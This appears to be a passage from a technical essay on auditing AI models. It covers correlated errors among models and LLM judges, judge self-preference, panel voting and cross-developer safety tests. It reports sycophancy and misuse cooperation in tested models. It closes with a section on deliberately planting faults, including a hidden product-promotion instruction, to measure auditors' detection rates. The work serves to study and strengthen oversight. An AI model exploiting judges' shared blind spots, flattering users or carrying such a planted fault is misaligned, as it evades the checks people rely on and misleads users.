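Goel and colleagues report that leading models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which fits the finding about accuracy. But part of the trend could come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, two perfect models will give the same answers to those questions and both be marked wrong. As models improve, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

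The trend also may not hold for every task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by language models failed on the same inputs more often than independence predicts. Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but different programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

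### Judges from different developers

The 2026 studies of judges tested newer models on a job that auditors give them in practice. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), each judge chose the better of two answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The table's last column applies the formula from the start of this section to the correlations these studies measured.

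| Judges compared | Average error correlation | Share of faults both would miss if each missed 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial judges with small open-weight ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Small open-weight judges with one another (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.20 | 2.8% |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Google's Gemini models with one another (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40 | 4.6% |
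| Leading judges from different developers (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |

The judges in the last row come from three developers and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors overlapped about as much among leading judges from different developers as among Gemini models, so using judges from different developers did not reduce the overlap in this test.

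The small judges in the first row had a low error correlation, but they were right only about two-thirds of the time. If one checker misses 10% of faults, another misses 34% and their errors have a correlation of 0.07, about 4.4% of faults get past both. With two strong checkers that each miss 10% and have a correlation of 0.42, the figure is 4.8%. The mixed pair does only slightly better because the weaker checker makes so many mistakes, even though they are more independent.

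*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports even higher correlations for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 events, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These figures are hard to interpret because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened and two forecasters picked numbers unrelated to each other or to the events, with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would still correlate at about 0.86. The direction of the models' bias is more informative. On average, all three overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

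### What an unrelated reference would gain

The regression by Kim and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much an unrelated reference model helps. In their larger dataset, two models of average accuracy would agree on about 54% of their joint errors if they shared a developer and architecture, and on about 40% if they shared neither. Chance accounts for 13%, so choosing the unrelated model removes about a third of the agreement above chance. In the smaller dataset, changing only the developer removes about 8% of it. An unrelated reference is therefore somewhat better, but its errors are still far from independent.

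These figures describe wrong answers to test questions, many of which probably come from facts that are hard to learn or misconceptions that are common on the web. By contrast, OpenAI's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins from a reward signal used for one personality, and a model from a developer that never trained on their answers would be unlikely to have the same habit. Comparison with an unrelated model should therefore help most with faults that arose in the lineage's own tuning, and least with faults that come from web text both models were trained on. However, unrelated models differ in so many ways that a small change is hard to see.

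An auditor choosing a model to check another can draw on *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software that models write and test. It calls vendor labels weak evidence that models' errors are independent, and recommends measuring the correlation between those errors and repeating the measurement whenever a model changes. It also cites two experiments. In one, majority voting among three programs written by agents cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, the gain from combining models was less than half of what independence would predict, and the choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

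To measure the correlation directly, the auditor can run both models on cases whose right answers she knows and count how often each is wrong and how often both are. This works for common errors but not for very rare ones. If each of two checkers missed one fault in 1,000 independently, both would miss one in a million, and she would need millions of known cases to confirm it. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, where they argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that aircraft need.

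In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a sign of overlap that doesn't require known answers. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models and ran the answers through a compression program. Such a program can store two texts in less space together than separately if they share patterns. They used this saving to calculate a distance between models, and corrected it for differences in how often each character appears.

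They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs that were further apart made fewer of the same mistakes, even after allowing for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between distance and shared errors was −0.216, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance, the average excess of shared errors fell from 0.167 in the closest group of pairs to 0.086 in the most distant, so even the most distant models shared more errors than chance predicts. An auditor could use the method to choose between candidate references, but the correlation is too weak to predict reliably how much any particular pair's errors overlap.

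### A judge from the same lineage

Like the reference model, a judge from the same lineage as the model it scores may share that model's faults. The effect depends on the kind of fault.

A judge's constant bias cancels out when two versions are compared, but a blind spot that covers the change itself does not. Suppose an update raises the share of flattering answers from 4% to 14%, and the judge, which also learned to flatter, detects only one such answer in ten. Its results will be 0.4% and 1.4%. They correctly show an increase, but of 1 point instead of 10, which most tests would miss.

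A judge can even get the direction wrong. Kim and colleagues studied the simplest sort of judge, which marks an answer correct if it matches its own. Its error in scoring a model is

inflation = share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer − share on which the model is right and the judge is wrong

Suppose the older version is right on 70 of 100 questions, gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12, and is right on 5 where the judge is wrong. The judge scores it at 70 + 12 − 5 = 77. An update then corrects 3 of the 12 shared mistakes. The true score rises to 73, but the judged score falls to 73 + 9 − 8 = 74, because the judge counted those mistakes as correct and marks the corrections as wrong. An update that instead taught the model 3 more of the judge's mistakes would raise the judged score.

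Real judges are less rigid, since they may accept an answer they would not have given, but their errors followed a similar pattern. They overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, in some cases especially models from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of more accurate ones.

Earlier experiments had shown that language models tend to favour their own answers. The usual remedy was to leave the judge out of the ranking or use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough. Nine judge models marked, without an answer key, free-form answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. All the models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which showed how accurate each model was and how similar its mistakes were to each judge's.

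Judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between the mark and κ*p*, the measure of similarity. For example, Alibaba's largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a much larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher when the questions were multiple-choice (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model).

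Judges may give similar models higher marks because those models are better, since capable judges resemble capable models. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Accuracy therefore explained a good part of the apparent favouritism, but all nine judges still favoured similar models. Some of the remaining correlation could reflect real differences in quality, because a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions may not match the quality of its free-form answers.

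The judge's bias may therefore differ between versions. If tuning makes the new version more like the judge, perhaps because the developer trained it on the judge's answers, its scores may rise without any improvement, and they may fall if tuning makes it less like the judge.

### Would a panel of judges help?

Another response to self-preference is to let several judges vote. For judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is roughly

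effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The errors of Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. On three datasets, the panel's majority vote ranged from 0.2 points more accurate than its best single member to 6.5 points less accurate. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

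The answers counted as right in that study were the majority opinions of 100 people, and many of the questions were hard to settle, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. That ambiguity doesn't explain the similar result from Hossain and colleagues, who found that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent judges on a task with clearer answers.

Extra votes from similar judges add little independent information, so an auditor who treats each vote as a separate observation will be too confident. In one part of that study, each sample of 100 questions gave 1,000 votes on which of two sets of answers was better. Counting every vote separately produced a significant result in 79% of the samples, while counting each question once did so in 52%.

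### Written limits on absolute rates

When an auditor subtracts one model's rate from another's, a fault they share disappears from the result. She can still find it by comparing each model's own rate with a limit written down beforehand.

In the earlier example, both models misbehave in 12% of their answers. With 500 independent answers from the deployed model, the 95% interval around 12% runs from about 9% to 15%. If the limit is 5%, the model clearly fails, and it doesn't matter that its predecessor would have failed too.

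The auditor can also estimate an upper limit on how often a fault occurs, even if she never saw it. If none of *n* independent answers shows the fault, she can be 95% confident that the true rate on such prompts is below about 3/*n*. This limit is about 1% for 300 clean answers, and lowering it to one in 10,000 would take 30,000.

This check has its own common causes of failure. People can only write a limit for behaviour they have thought of, and OpenAI's release process in April 2025 had no test for flattery. A limit copied from an older model's results carries over that model's faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that combining different models does not correct a mistake in the specification they all work from. If a medical guideline gives the wrong dose, every checker that follows the guideline will approve that dose.

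An absolute test also needs a judge to decide whether each answer breaks the rule. If the judge is a model from the same lineage, its blind spot again affects the result, and even a constant bias does not cancel as it would in a comparison. With a judge that recognises only one flattering answer in ten, a model whose true rate is 12% would have a measured rate of 1.2% and pass a 5% limit. An absolute test therefore needs a more accurate judge than a comparison does, or people who check a sample of the answers, including ones that the judge passed.

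### Models and evaluators from another developer

A developer can use another developer's model as a reference or judge, or let that developer's staff design and run the tests. The measurements above suggest that using the other model gives a modest gain. Involving outside staff may help more, because other people have different ideas about what could go wrong.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, in up to 70% of cases on some tests. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of the questions but also made more things up.

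Anthropic also found some sycophancy in every model it tested from either developer, except OpenAI's o3. An auditor who compared most of these models only with one another would have missed part of the sycophancy because the models shared it, even though they came from different companies. Anthropic detected it because its testers scored each model directly for sycophancy.

Such an exchange is still a weaker check than it sounds. Both companies tune their models on human and machine preferences and read the same research, so their tests may leave out the same things. Each developer also designs its tests around the weaknesses of its own models, so a rival's models may look better or worse than they would on a neutral test. Neither company tested the other's unreleased models, so the exercise did not check the next release.

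### Planted faults

None of these checks tells the auditor how many faults remain. Software testers have a way to estimate that, called fault seeding. Someone plants faults in the program without telling the testers, who then search for faults as usual. The share of planted faults that they find serves as an estimate of the share of natural ones:

natural faults in total ≈ natural faults found × planted faults / planted faults found

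Suppose the auditor's colleagues plant 10 faults in a model, and her search finds 8 of them along with 12 natural faults. She seems to find 80% of faults, so the model has an estimated 12 × 10/8 = 15 natural faults, about 3 of which she has not found.

The estimate is imprecise with so few planted faults. If she finds 8 of 10, her true detection rate could be from about 44% to 97%, so the total could be from 12 to 27. Planting 100 faults and finding 80 would narrow the total to about 14 to 17. But each planted fault may need its own tuning run, and several faults in one model may interfere with one another.

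A more serious problem is the assumption that planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones. If the auditor detects 80% of planted faults but only 40% of natural ones, the 12 natural faults she found imply a total of 30, and she has missed 18 instead of 3. Planted faults may well be easier to find, because narrow tuning leaves traces that are unusually easy to read. People also tend to plant the kinds of faults they know about, which are the kinds the auditor is looking for.

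She could avoid planting faults by comparing two auditors' findings, but she would again have to assume that their errors are independent. If one auditor finds *n*₁ natural faults, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. In the example at the start of this section, each checker finds 900 of the 1,000 faults, and about 853 are on both lists, so the estimate is 900 × 900 / 853, or about 950. Together they have found about 947, so about 3 faults seem to remain. The true number is 53, because the estimate leaves out the 50 faults that a common cause hides from both checkers.

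To test a check for shared faults, a developer can plant a fault in the base model and then tune both the reference and the test model from it. If the fault is equally strong in both, a comparison between them should find nothing, and the developer can see whether the written limits or the outside evaluators catch it. The developer should plant some faults in pretraining data, some in preference data and some in a reward signal, and report the detection rate for each, because a single average would depend on how many easily detected faults were planted.

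An outside auditor cannot plant a fault in the weights of a closed model. She can ask the developer to plant faults in some models without telling her which, or practise on an open-weight model of similar size. On a closed endpoint she can imitate a fault with a hidden instruction, for example to recommend one company's products, and give the endpoint to colleagues who don't know about the instruction. That tests whether her colleagues would notice the behaviour in the answers, but not whether they could find a fault that training had put in the weights.
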